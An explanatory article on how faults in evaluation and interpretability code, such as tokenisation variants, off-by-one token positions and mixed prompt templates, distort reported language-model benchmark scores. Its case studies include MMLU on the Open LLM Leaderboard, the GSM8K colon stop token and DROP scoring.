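# Measurement-code errors in language-model evaluation and interpretability: tokenisation variants, wrong token positions and mixed prompt templates

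## How a language model's output becomes a reported number

A measurement-code error is a fault in the software that researchers use to test a language model or examine its internal states. The model itself is unaffected, but the program around it builds the wrong input, reads the wrong part of the output or does the wrong arithmetic, and a wrong number ends up in a paper or on a leaderboard. These errors are hard to notice because the program usually runs to the end and prints a plausible number.

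A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. An evaluation harness is the program that builds prompts from the questions, runs a model on them, reads its outputs and computes a score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a score as the result of a sequence of steps: dataset, prompt, inference, answer extraction and aggregation. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found single settings in these steps that moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

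### From a question to tokens

MMLU is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example that asks how glucose enters a muscle cell. The options are (A) through a transporter protein called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through the enzyme hexokinase, and (D) through monocarboxylic acid transporters. The correct answer is A.

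The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text and special tokens that surround every question. A typical template opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on some subject, gives the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". For MMLU, harnesses usually put five solved examples before the question, which makes the model more likely to continue with a letter.

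Next the harness splits the text into tokens, which are the words, parts of words or single characters that a model reads and predicts. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word has different numbers with and without a space before it. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 and space-plus-"Hello" is token 18435. *Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates the same effect for answer letters with Llama 3.1's tokeniser, where "D" is 35 and space-plus-"D" is 423.

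These are tokenisation variants, different token sequences that express the same answer. They look the same in print, but the model assigns each its own probability, so a harness that looks up only token 35 misses the probability of token 423. Either lookup is defensible, since the bare letter matches the letters in the option list, while space-plus-letter is what the tokeniser produces from the finished line "Answer: D".

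Tokenising the prompt and answer separately can also produce different tokens from tokenising them together. If the template ends in "Answer:" and a trailing space, separate tokenisation gives a colon, a lone space and a bare "A", while tokenising the joined text gives a colon followed by space-plus-"A" as one token. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* documents a similar mismatch between two ways of building a chat prompt. The instruction marker's opening bracket became token 518 when the code encoded the start marker and instruction marker separately, but token 29961 when it encoded them as one string.

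Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that most widely used tokenisers do not guarantee that the two procedures agree. They develop the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool from the non-profit group EleutherAI, which moves any trailing space from the prompt into the answer before tokenising. This removes most of the problem, though they say it does not remove all of it.

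### Which row scores which token

The model returns a table with one row for each token position in the input and one column for each entry in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Each cell holds a logit, the raw score for one possible next token. The softmax function turns a row of logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

The row of a model's output at a given position holds the prediction for the token at the next position. In an example from the LM Evaluation Harness documentation page *lm base class*, the input is a start marker followed by tokens 0, 1 and 2, and the predictions are for tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3.

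So take a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens, and count from zero. The answer occupies positions n to n+m−1 of the joined text. The rows that score it are n−1 to n+m−2. Here is a small case with an invented division into tokens, where the prompt "Glucose enters via" has three tokens and the answer "GLUT4" also has three:

| Row | Token at this position | Token the row predicts | Scores the answer? |
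|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Glucose" | " enters" | no |
| 1 | " enters" | " via" | no |
| 2 | " via" | " GL" | yes |
| 3 | " GL" | "UT" | yes |
| 4 | "UT" | "4" | yes |
| 5 | "4" | whatever comes next | no |

With n = 3 and m = 3 the rule gives rows 2 to 4. If the model assigns the three answer tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented figures), the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. In practice harnesses add logarithms, since products of many small numbers soon become too small for the computer to store. For a prompt x and answer tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁:

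log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 0 to m−1.

Each term is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if the model would have written different ones. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the harness score the whole answer in one forward pass.

Biderman and colleagues leave the last answer token out of the input because the row it would produce isn't used. With n prompt tokens and m answer tokens, the output therefore has n+m−1 rows, and the last m are used to score the answer. They label each row by the position of the token it predicts, so the first of these m rows is n in their formula. In a zero-indexed array that row has index n−1, so a programmer who copies n from the formula is off by one.

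If an off-by-one error makes the code read the example one row too late, at rows 3 to 5, it looks up the probability of " GL" immediately after " GL", then of "UT" after "UT", then of "4" after "4". If these probabilities were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 (again invented values), their product would be 0.00000002 instead of the correct 0.36. No error message appears, because each lookup returns a valid probability from the model.

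The fault is harder still to spot when the answer is a single letter. The correct row is n−1, at the colon of "Answer:". If the harness reads one row too early, at the word "Answer", it gets the model's predictions for the colon, and all four letters have tiny probabilities. The harness still records the most probable of the four as the model's choice. The question and options are already in the input by then, so those tiny probabilities may carry some trace of the right answer. Accuracy could then be a little above the 25% expected from guessing, and the result would look like a weak model.

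### From rows to an answer, and from answers to a score

Once it has the right row, the harness can compare the probabilities of the four letters and take the highest. This method, called log-likelihood scoring, chooses among fixed answers by the probability the model assigns to each, without generating text. It also works for whole phrases, but then length matters, because each extra token multiplies the phrase's probability by another number below 1. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* lists the usual corrections, which include dividing the summed logarithm by the number of tokens or bytes. For example, if a two-token option has a log-probability of −4 and a six-token option has −6, the short option has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average per token (−1 against −2).

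Alternatively, the harness can have the model generate text. It picks a token from the last row, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating until a stopping rule applies. An extraction rule then searches the text for an answer.

Log-likelihood scoring and generation can give different results on the same question. In an example that Hugging Face offers as an illustration rather than a typical case, the correct letter is the most probable of the four options, but the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". The model gets the point under log-likelihood scoring but not under generation. On RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the open model Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under log-likelihood scoring and 45.7% on generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, no fixed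 correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Generation is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is often the only option because many commercial services do not expose the model's probabilities. Log-likelihood scoring suits models that have not been trained to follow instructions, because they may rank the options well but fail to write one in the expected form.

Averaging results across questions can mislead in at least two ways. First, the average depends on how subjects are weighted. Suppose a model answers 90% of 100 questions correctly in one subject and 50% of 900 questions correctly in another. Its average over questions is 54%, but its average over subjects is 70%. MMLU's official script averages over questions, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice moves results by several percentage points. Second, the average depends on which answers are counted.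 On a task with 1,000 questions, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the released code could parse, both of them correct. The benchmark excluded unparseable answers, so the score was 100%. Counted over all questions, it was 0.2%.

### Reading internal states

Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its output, depends on token positions in the same way. Each layer computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers, for every token position, and later layers build on these vectors. GPT-2's standard configuration has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Hugging Face's library can return 13 vectors for each token, one from before the first layer and one from each layer.

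Interpretability code copies the activation vector at a chosen layer and position. It may use many such vectors to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from activations. In activation patching, the code copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. The effect is often reported as a logit difference, the logit of one answer token minus that of another. All of these measurements need an answer position, the place in the token sequence where the code reads a probability or an internal state for the answer. If the model hasn't yet given the answer, the natural choice is the last prompt token, n−1, because the final activation there produces the row of logits for the answer's first token.

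An activation vector has no label showing which token position it came from. A vector from the neighbouring token also has 768 entries, so a probe will train on it without any error message. It is easy to read the wrong position when code processes prompts in a batch, because the code adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts. According to the documentation, GPT-2 prompts should be padded on the right, which makes "the last position" a padding token in every prompt except the longest.

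### Why a score moves

An apparent change is a difference between two reported results caused by the measurement code rather than the model. A score can change for three reasons, and the right conclusion depends on which one applies.

The simplest way a reported number can go wrong is through a coding error. NVIDIA's *Tokenizer Alignment* notes that if the harness tokenises candidate answers differently from the model under test, it scores the wrong token IDs and the metric is "not meaningful". Berriche and colleagues found another error in SecEval, a benchmark that capped answers at five tokens. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no cap below 16, so every request failed and the model answered no questions. The harness then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% from letters that happened to appear in them. With the cap at 16, GPT-5.4 scored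 81.4%.

An undocumented choice can make scores incomparable even when the choice is defensible. ARC, a set of school science questions, has two common formats. One shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The other lists lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. When Biderman and colleagues ran both on the harder part of ARC with models from 2022 and 2023, Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the first format and 81.3% in the second, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% and 26.6%. They infer that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models reported ARC in the lettered format, a choice they consider reasonable but could not find documented. Both of Mixtral's scores are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one developer's 81% with another's 57% if they used different formats. The best-known dispute of this sort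 began when the LLaMA model's MMLU score on a public leaderboard was well below the one in its developers' own paper.

It is not always clear from the code whether a setting is an error or a choice. The CyberMetric paper, which describes another security benchmark, specifies random sampling of the model's answers, but the released script in effect always takes the most probable token. One model's score differs by 40 points between the two settings. Only the benchmark's developers could say whether the script has a bug or the paper is out of date.

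The remaining cause is a model's real sensitivity to wording. The code is correct, but the model responds differently when the template changes slightly. This is a finding about the model, because anyone who runs correct code will reproduce it and users who rephrase their questions may encounter it too. The effect of a coding error, by contrast, disappears once someone fixes the code, and users would never encounter it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures this sensitivity as a trait of the model, comparing 50 open models under templates that differ only in details such as letter case and separators.

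Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates is real. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and attributed much of the variation to rigid scoring. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and a second model judged them.

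That is strong evidence that the letter probabilities exaggerated the instability of Gemma-2's answers, but some instability remains. Human annotators in the same study marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, the hard science set, the verdict stayed the same across templates for only 52% of questions, and changes like these can occur even when the average score is stable.

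A model's real sensitivity to the prompt template can also produce an apparent change in ability. If a laboratory tests last year's model with one template and this year's with another, both scores may be correct, but part of the reported gain may come from the change of template. Running both models with both templates would show how much.

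## MMLU: three scoring programs, three rankings

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used the EleutherAI harness to test each submitted model on four benchmarks, including MMLU. By June, users had noticed that LLaMA-65B, the largest of the LLaMA models Meta had released a few months earlier, scored about 15 percentage points lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. It also scored lower than Falcon-40B, a newer model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

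In the leaderboard forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, some users suspected undisclosed prompts, and one wondered whether Meta's number was false. The person who had implemented MMLU for Meta posted the prompt format there. Hugging Face examined the code and found that Meta had adapted the script published by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley instead of using the EleutherAI harness. A forum user had already got close to Meta's figure with a third program, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which also included MMLU. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs.

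### What each program put in the prompt, and what it scored

| Program | Opening line naming the subject | Label before the question | Label before the options | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's original code | yes | none | none | the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D |
| HELM | yes | "Question:" | none | the letter that the model generates |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | no | "Question:" | "Choices:" | the probability of each full answer |

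All three prompts begin with five solved examples and end in "Answer:", though the order of the examples can vary. Meta's implementer pointed out that truncation can also change the prompt. Some questions are so long that the prompt exceeds the model's input limit when the five examples are included, and his code then dropped text from the beginning. Another user warned that a program that cuts from the end would delete the question.

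The programs differ more in what they count as an answer. Berkeley's code compares the log-likelihoods of the four letters. HELM uses generation, so a model gets credit only if the correct letter is its most probable next token in the whole vocabulary. The harness also compared log-likelihoods, but of whole answers.

Accounts of the harness differ on whether the "whole answer" included the letter. Hugging Face describes it as the letter plus the text, such as "A." followed by the first option. A harness developer in the forum thread described the target as the text alone. In the thread's example, where option B is the number 4, the target was "B" in Meta's code and "4" in the harness. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, also describe versions before 0.4.0 as scoring the text alone. This account is more plausible because, after "A.", a model can copy the rest of the option from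 the prompt with near certainty. Scoring letter plus text should therefore give nearly the same result as scoring the letter, but the actual results were far apart.

### The scores

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness | Harness minus original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 | −3.1 |
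| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 | +9.6 |

LLaMA-65B leads under the two letter-based programs, the original code and HELM, while Falcon-40B leads under the harness. LLaMA-30B beats Falcon-40B under both letter-based programs but scores 7 points below it under the harness. The original code and HELM disagree only about the order of the bottom three models. All three score within 3 points of the 25% expected from guessing, so their order means very little.

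Hugging Face calls LLaMA-65B's gap a "30% difference in score", which is easy to misread as 30 percentage points. The higher score, given as 0.637 in the post's text, is about 30% above the lower score of 0.488, a gap of about 15 percentage points.

The wording of the prompt probably explains little of the difference in scores. HELM and the original code use slightly different prompts and different scoring rules, yet no model's score changes by more than 2.4 points between them. For each of the three largest LLaMA models, the change is 0.1 points. With five solved examples in the prompt, a capable model's most probable next token is nearly always one of the four answer letters, so HELM's stricter rule rarely changes the result.

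Full-answer scoring also narrows the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points under the original code to 19 under the harness. Biderman and colleagues later saw a similar pattern when they compared letter scoring with answer-text scoring, using prompts that listed the lettered options but gave no solved examples. Scoring the texts instead of the letters lowered Mistral-7B from 58.6% to 48.3% and Mixtral-8x7B from 67.1% to 59.7%, but raised Falcon-7B from 25.4% to 29.1%. They examined GPT-NeoX-20B's output under the lettered format and concluded that it was failing to follow the format, even on questions it could answer in another form. So a weak model may rank the right text slightly above the others without being able to name its letter, while the wording of the options only adds noise for a stronger model that can name the letter.

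### How full-answer scoring can change the choice

Here is the glucose question again, with invented probabilities and token counts. The correct answer is A.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Total log-probability of the text | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 0.50 | 8 | −9.6 | −1.20 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 0.20 | 6 | −7.8 | −1.30 |
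| C. via hexokinase | 0.20 | 4 | −6.0 | −1.50 |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 0.10 | 7 | −6.3 | −0.90 |

The original code and HELM both pick A. HELM does so because the four letters hold all the probability, so no other token can exceed 0.50. Full-answer scoring without normalisation picks C, which has the highest total largely because it is the shortest. Dividing by the number of tokens picks D, because its text contains a set phrase and the model can predict most of "monocarboxylic" after the first piece, which raises the average. The model is the same each time, and none of the calculations contains a bug.

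Dividing by the number of bytes (37, 31, 14 and 36) also gives D. The harness reports this version because, as EleutherAI explains, per-token averages depend on the tokeniser. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every text and still get different averages if their tokenisers split the text differently. The leaderboard's MMLU column used the unnormalised total, according to a user in thomwolf's thread *MMLU blog post discussion*.

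### A tokenisation fault that hit only LLaMA

An encoding fault, as well as the choice between letters and answer texts, lowered LLaMA's scores. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard's version of the harness encoded the prompt and the answer incorrectly. The fault affected only models based on LLaMA, which the user found strange.

The likely reason is a habit of LLaMA's tokeniser. Quarel (2024), in *I blame the tokenizer*, notes that the Llama 2 tokeniser pads the front of a text with a space. Suppose a harness encodes the answer separately from the prompt, and the answer already begins with a space, as in space-plus-"4". LLaMA's tokeniser adds another, so the harness scores an answer with two spaces in front of it. In ordinary text there would be one. The model has rarely seen the doubled space in that position, so the probabilities are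 less reliable, and the harm need not be equal across the four options. Tokenisers that add no space, such as GPT-NeoX's, would not cause this problem. A harness can avoid it by tokenising the prompt and answer together and then cutting the tokens at the end of the prompt. (Where the space before an answer letter goes can also matter when the code has no such fault.)

ARC gives a clearer estimate of how much LLaMA's handling of spaces lowered scores, because the switch from answer texts to letters affected only MMLU. In *Score gap in arc challenge*, a user reported that two LLaMA-based models, SuperPlatty-30B and GPlatty-30B, scored 59.2 and 60.1 on the leaderboard when they should have scored 66.1 and 66, losses of about 7 and 6 points. Hugging Face's team replied that the handling of spaces had put LLaMA-based models at a disadvantage, and began to re-run them all.

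On MMLU the two causes are harder to separate. The user who reported the fault expected the newer harness to raise LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average and LLaMA-65B to 63.7, and attributed the gains to the tokenisation fix. But at about the same time, another change to the harness replaced answer texts with letters. The contributor who wrote it, known on the forum as olmer, reported that it gave LLaMA-13B a score of 46.9, the same as in Meta's paper, while the old version gave 37.7 in Hugging Face's table. For LLaMA-7B he got 32.2, against 35.1 in the paper. This suggests that the switch to letters closed most of the MMLU gap, and that the tokenisation fix does not account for all of LLaMA-65B's expected 15-point gain.

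That summer, the developers of Open LLaMA asked Hugging Face to take their models off the leaderboard until it could re-run them. According to the team's reply in DhanOS's thread *Open LLaMA models are missing now?*, the "fast" and "slow" versions of their tokeniser did not match.

### Was any of the three programs wrong?

The tokenisation fault was clearly an error. It is harder to judge whether a program should score answer letters, generated text or full answers, and forum users defended and criticised each method.

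One user in thomwolf's thread thought HELM was right to reject an answer that the model would never give in a chat. Another called HELM broken because chatty models tend not to begin a reply with a letter. Hugging Face worried that comparing only four letters gives weaker models too much help. The harness developer defended scoring the answer text because it was closer to normal practice in language research, and said that if the choice mattered, the benchmarks were at fault.

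The change of leader shows that a common prompt does not guarantee the right ranking, contrary to one user's argument that it would distort only the absolute scores. The comparison was also uneven between the two leading models. Biderman and colleagues report that the Falcon team had scored answer texts when it released its models, so the leaderboard's method resembled the one Falcon's developers had used but differed from the one LLaMA's developers had used.

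None of the three scoring rules is a bug, but their results should not all be called "MMLU score". Berkeley's rule has the best claim to that name, since the benchmark's creators defined it and Meta had used it. Biderman and colleagues say they follow model developers' practice when the developers agree and an official implementation when they don't, and the harness did switch to scoring answer letters. Even after that change, the leaderboard did not match Berkeley's method exactly, because it took a simple average over the 57 subjects, while Berkeley's script averages over questions.

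Full-answer scoring might help developers of small models detect some knowledge earlier, since several small models in the table score near 25% on letters but 33% to 35% on full answers. A research team at Hugging Face later chose this method deliberately. In yixinsong's thread *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, users who tested the team's 1.7-billion-parameter models with the harness got scores that didn't match the team's, and the team explained that it compares whole answers instead of letters. The old confusion had returned because both scores were still called "MMLU".

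Two programs can score the same model differently even when both have it write its answers. A script by Francis Yao, who had publicised LLaMA's low score, had the models write their answers, as HELM does. According to a forum user, it gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B 49%, 8 points below Falcon's score under HELM.

### GSM8K: a colon that ended the answer

Hugging Face used one fixed version of the harness for every model to keep results comparable, so the leaderboard also kept any faults in that version. One of them affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The model writes out its working, and the harness extracts the final number. Generation stops when the model produces a stop symbol, which is text that marks the end of an answer. The stop symbols for GSM8K were "Question:", "Question" and a plain colon.

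Ending answers at a colon was a mistake, because people and models often use one in the middle of a calculation. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* gives an example in which the model has to average three typing speeds. It correctly works out the missing speed, writes that it will add the three and divide by 3, and puts a colon before the sum. The harness cuts the answer off there and marks it wrong, although the full answer would have ended in 52, which is correct.

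ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, measured the effect by removing the colon from the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version that Abacus.AI had trained further, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap fell from 18 points to 2. Abacus.AI had an obvious interest in the result, but the mechanism is easy to check, and Hugging Face accepted it.

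Hugging Face kept the setting for the time being. It argued that the overall ranking should be fair because every model faced the same setup, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It also lacked the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models. That constraint was real, but the fairness argument is weak, because the same rule lowered one model's score by 21 points and another's by only 5, the difference being how many colons each used. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's 2024 announcement of a second version of the leaderboard, conceded that the colon had "unfairly pushed down" many verbose models. Some of these, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K but did decently on a harder mathematics test.

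An unrelated GSM8K bug affected about 150 models in late 2023, as the team confirmed in Weyaxi's thread *About GSM8K Scores*. A user in Korabbit's thread *rating issue about "gsm8k" eval* reported scores of 0.5746 on a local run and 0.2631 on the leaderboard. Hugging Face fixed the bug by 4 December, months before the complaints about Llama 3, but did not explain its cause in either thread.

### DROP: correct numbers that never matched

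DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) asks a model to find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. Hugging Face added it to its Open LLM Leaderboard in November 2023. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on every other benchmark. Users in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) spotted a correct answer from Mistral 7B that received no credit. Hugging Face published its findings soon afterwards in *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive*.

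The scoring code converts numbers to a standard form before it compares them, so the reference answer "10" becomes "10.0". It splits the model's output at spaces and hyphens, but not at line breaks. In one example, the model wrote "10", left a blank line, and began a new passage with the word "Passage". The code treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage" as one unit, and did not convert it because it isn't a number. A later step separated the words and produced a plain "10", which does not match "10.0", so the correct answer scored zero.

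The harness caused further errors by ending generation at the first full stop. The same character serves as the decimal point, so a model about to write 12.25 was cut off after 12. No model got a decimal answer right. The better models also tended to imitate the solved examples in the prompt, so after answering they began writing another passage and continued until its first full stop.

Those extra words count against a model because DROP uses an F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave):

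F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the census example, the model's output contains seven distinct words after processing. Even if the number had matched, recall would have been 1 and precision 1/7, so the correct answer would have received an F1 of only 0.25.

Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break, and the recalculated scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and the team estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the examples. A full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of processor time, much of it on DROP, so the team removed the benchmark. After talking to EleutherAI, it also concluded that the harness followed the official DROP code very closely, which is usually the safe choice but here reproduced the official code's faults.

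Hugging Face's team spent a couple of weeks checking the task code and model outputs by hand for the second version of the leaderboard. That version's hardest mathematics test still had a scoring problem, which the company later described in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*.

### Do implementations still disagree?

HELM's developers returned to MMLU in 2024. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested 25 models on all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five examples for each subject, and published every prompt and prediction. They had the models generate the letter of their answer, partly because services such as Anthropic's did not provide token probabilities.

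Mai and Liang's HELM scores were often close to the developers' own, and the largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1 (78.5 reported, 73.5 on HELM). All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Most of the open models scored within 2 points of their reported results, and more of them scored higher on HELM than lower. Developers of closed models may have used more favourable prompts or internal versions, but HELM's setup may also have lowered some of their scores. Claude 2 required a different prompt format, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give a single letter.

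In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI compared how four open-source libraries implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. The libraries were the EleutherAI harness, OpenAI's simple-evals and gpt-oss, and openbench from the chip company Groq. Each has its own prompt template. The harness template includes an instruction to think step by step, simple-evals also specifies the format of the last line, and gpt-oss puts its only instruction after the answer options. The libraries' default temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, range from 0 to 1.

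Changing the prompt and temperature had little measurable effect when Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the range. A real effect of a few points would also be hard to detect with so few questions.

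Epoch AI found larger problems with the companies that host open models. Some cut answers off below their advertised length limit, much as the colon had cut answers off in GSM8K, and others returned empty responses or errors. In one case, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason did not reach Amazon's service correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator using a correct prompt template would still have attributed that result to the model.

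## The space before the answer letter

Even a harness without the doubled-space bug that lowered LLaMA's scores has to treat the single space in "Answer: D" as part of either the prompt or the answer, and the choice changes the score. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense measured the effect in *Mind the Gap*, testing 15 open models on MMLU and five other multiple-choice datasets.

The study compared two settings. In the bare-letter setting, the prompt ends with a colon and a space, and the harness compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the space-plus-letter setting, the prompt ends at the colon, and the harness compares the probabilities of the same letters, each with a leading space (" A", " B", " C" and " D"). In the bare-letter setting, the model reads one more token, a lone space, and the harness uses the next-token probabilities after that space.

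MMLU's creators and the EleutherAI harness attached the space to the answer letter, while other groups left it in the prompt. Lighteval, an evaluation program from Hugging Face, varied between datasets.

An answer letter with no space before it is the same token as its label in the option list, which might help the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the first layer. In Llama 3.1, the label "A" has a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 1 with the answer "A" and 0.33 with the answer "B". When the answer letters have a leading space, the similarities are 0.60 and 0.22, so the matching letter stands out less.

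### Results on MMLU and five other datasets

All 15 models scored higher on MMLU with space-plus-letter, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The table shows results for eight of the models, including a measure of calibration error explained below.

| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space-plus-letter | Calibration error, bare letter | Calibration error, space-plus-letter |
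|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |

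Qwen 2.5 72B replaces Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place. The lead is small in both settings, at 0.4 and 0.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The only other models to change places are Gemma 3 4B and its Instruct version. So the choice of token can change the order of models with close scores, but most of this ranking stays the same.

GPT Neo's gain is statistically significant, but both of its scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Changing the token probably altered which letters the model tends to pick without revealing any knowledge.

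*Mind the Gap* reports accuracy differences of up to 11% in its abstract, far more than anything in the MMLU table. That figure is for Qwen 2.5 72B, and the paper's text attributes it to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. But the full results table shows a gain of 1.3 points on HellaSwag (76.7 to 78.0) and 11.7 points on TruthfulQA (63.3 to 75.0), a test about common misconceptions. Either the text or the table must contain an error.

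The 11.7-point difference is an extreme case, whichever dataset it came from. On the easier part of ARC, ten of the 15 models gained less than 1 point. The direction of the effect is more impressive than its size, because space-plus-letter did better in 74 of the 75 pairs of scores across the five extra datasets and tied in the other.

### Calibration and the control with numbers

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 0.7. To measure this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

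ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the bins,

where nₘ is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 90% and are right 84% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 50% and are right 48% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points.

Attaching the space to the letter lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for 12 models and raised it for three: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B and, very slightly, Gemma 3 4B Instruct. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell to a fifth of its earlier value. Confidence is calculated over the four letters only, so the ECE does not reflect any probability the model gives to other tokens.

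The effect persisted in Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included five solved examples tokenised in the same way as the scored answer. Accuracy rose from 63.90% to 65.78% when the space and letter formed one token instead of two, so five examples with separate tokens were evidently not enough to close the gap. In translations of MMLU into Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese, the same model gained between 2.3 and 4.3 points.

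When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to 0.5 points (69.64% to 70.11%) and was no longer significant, although the ECE still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. The written reasoning usually makes the answer clear before the final token, so the form of that token matters less. The same is probably true of newer models that reason before they answer, but the experiment did not test this.

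Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also replaced the letters with the numbers 1 to 4. Llama 3.1's tokeniser always separates a space from the digit after it, so both settings produce the same tokens. Accuracy was 62.21% and the ECE was 1.94 in both. The matching results are a useful check on the code, since any difference would have pointed to a bug in the comparison, but they do not explain why results with letters are better when the space is attached.

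### Is the more accurate setting the more valid one?

*Mind the Gap* recommends attaching the space to the letter and ranking models only in that setting, on the grounds that this improves accuracy and calibration. Better accuracy is a weak reason by itself. On MMLU, scoring full answers instead of letters raised the accuracy of three weak models by 7 to 10 points and lowered LLaMA-65B's by 15, so choosing the higher-scoring method would have meant using different methods for different models. Accuracy also can't guide the choice when questions have no correct answer, as in surveys of a model's opinions.

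Llama 3.1 8B answered about 345 more MMLU questions correctly with space-plus-letter than with the bare letter, so the bare-letter setting probably understated what the model knows.

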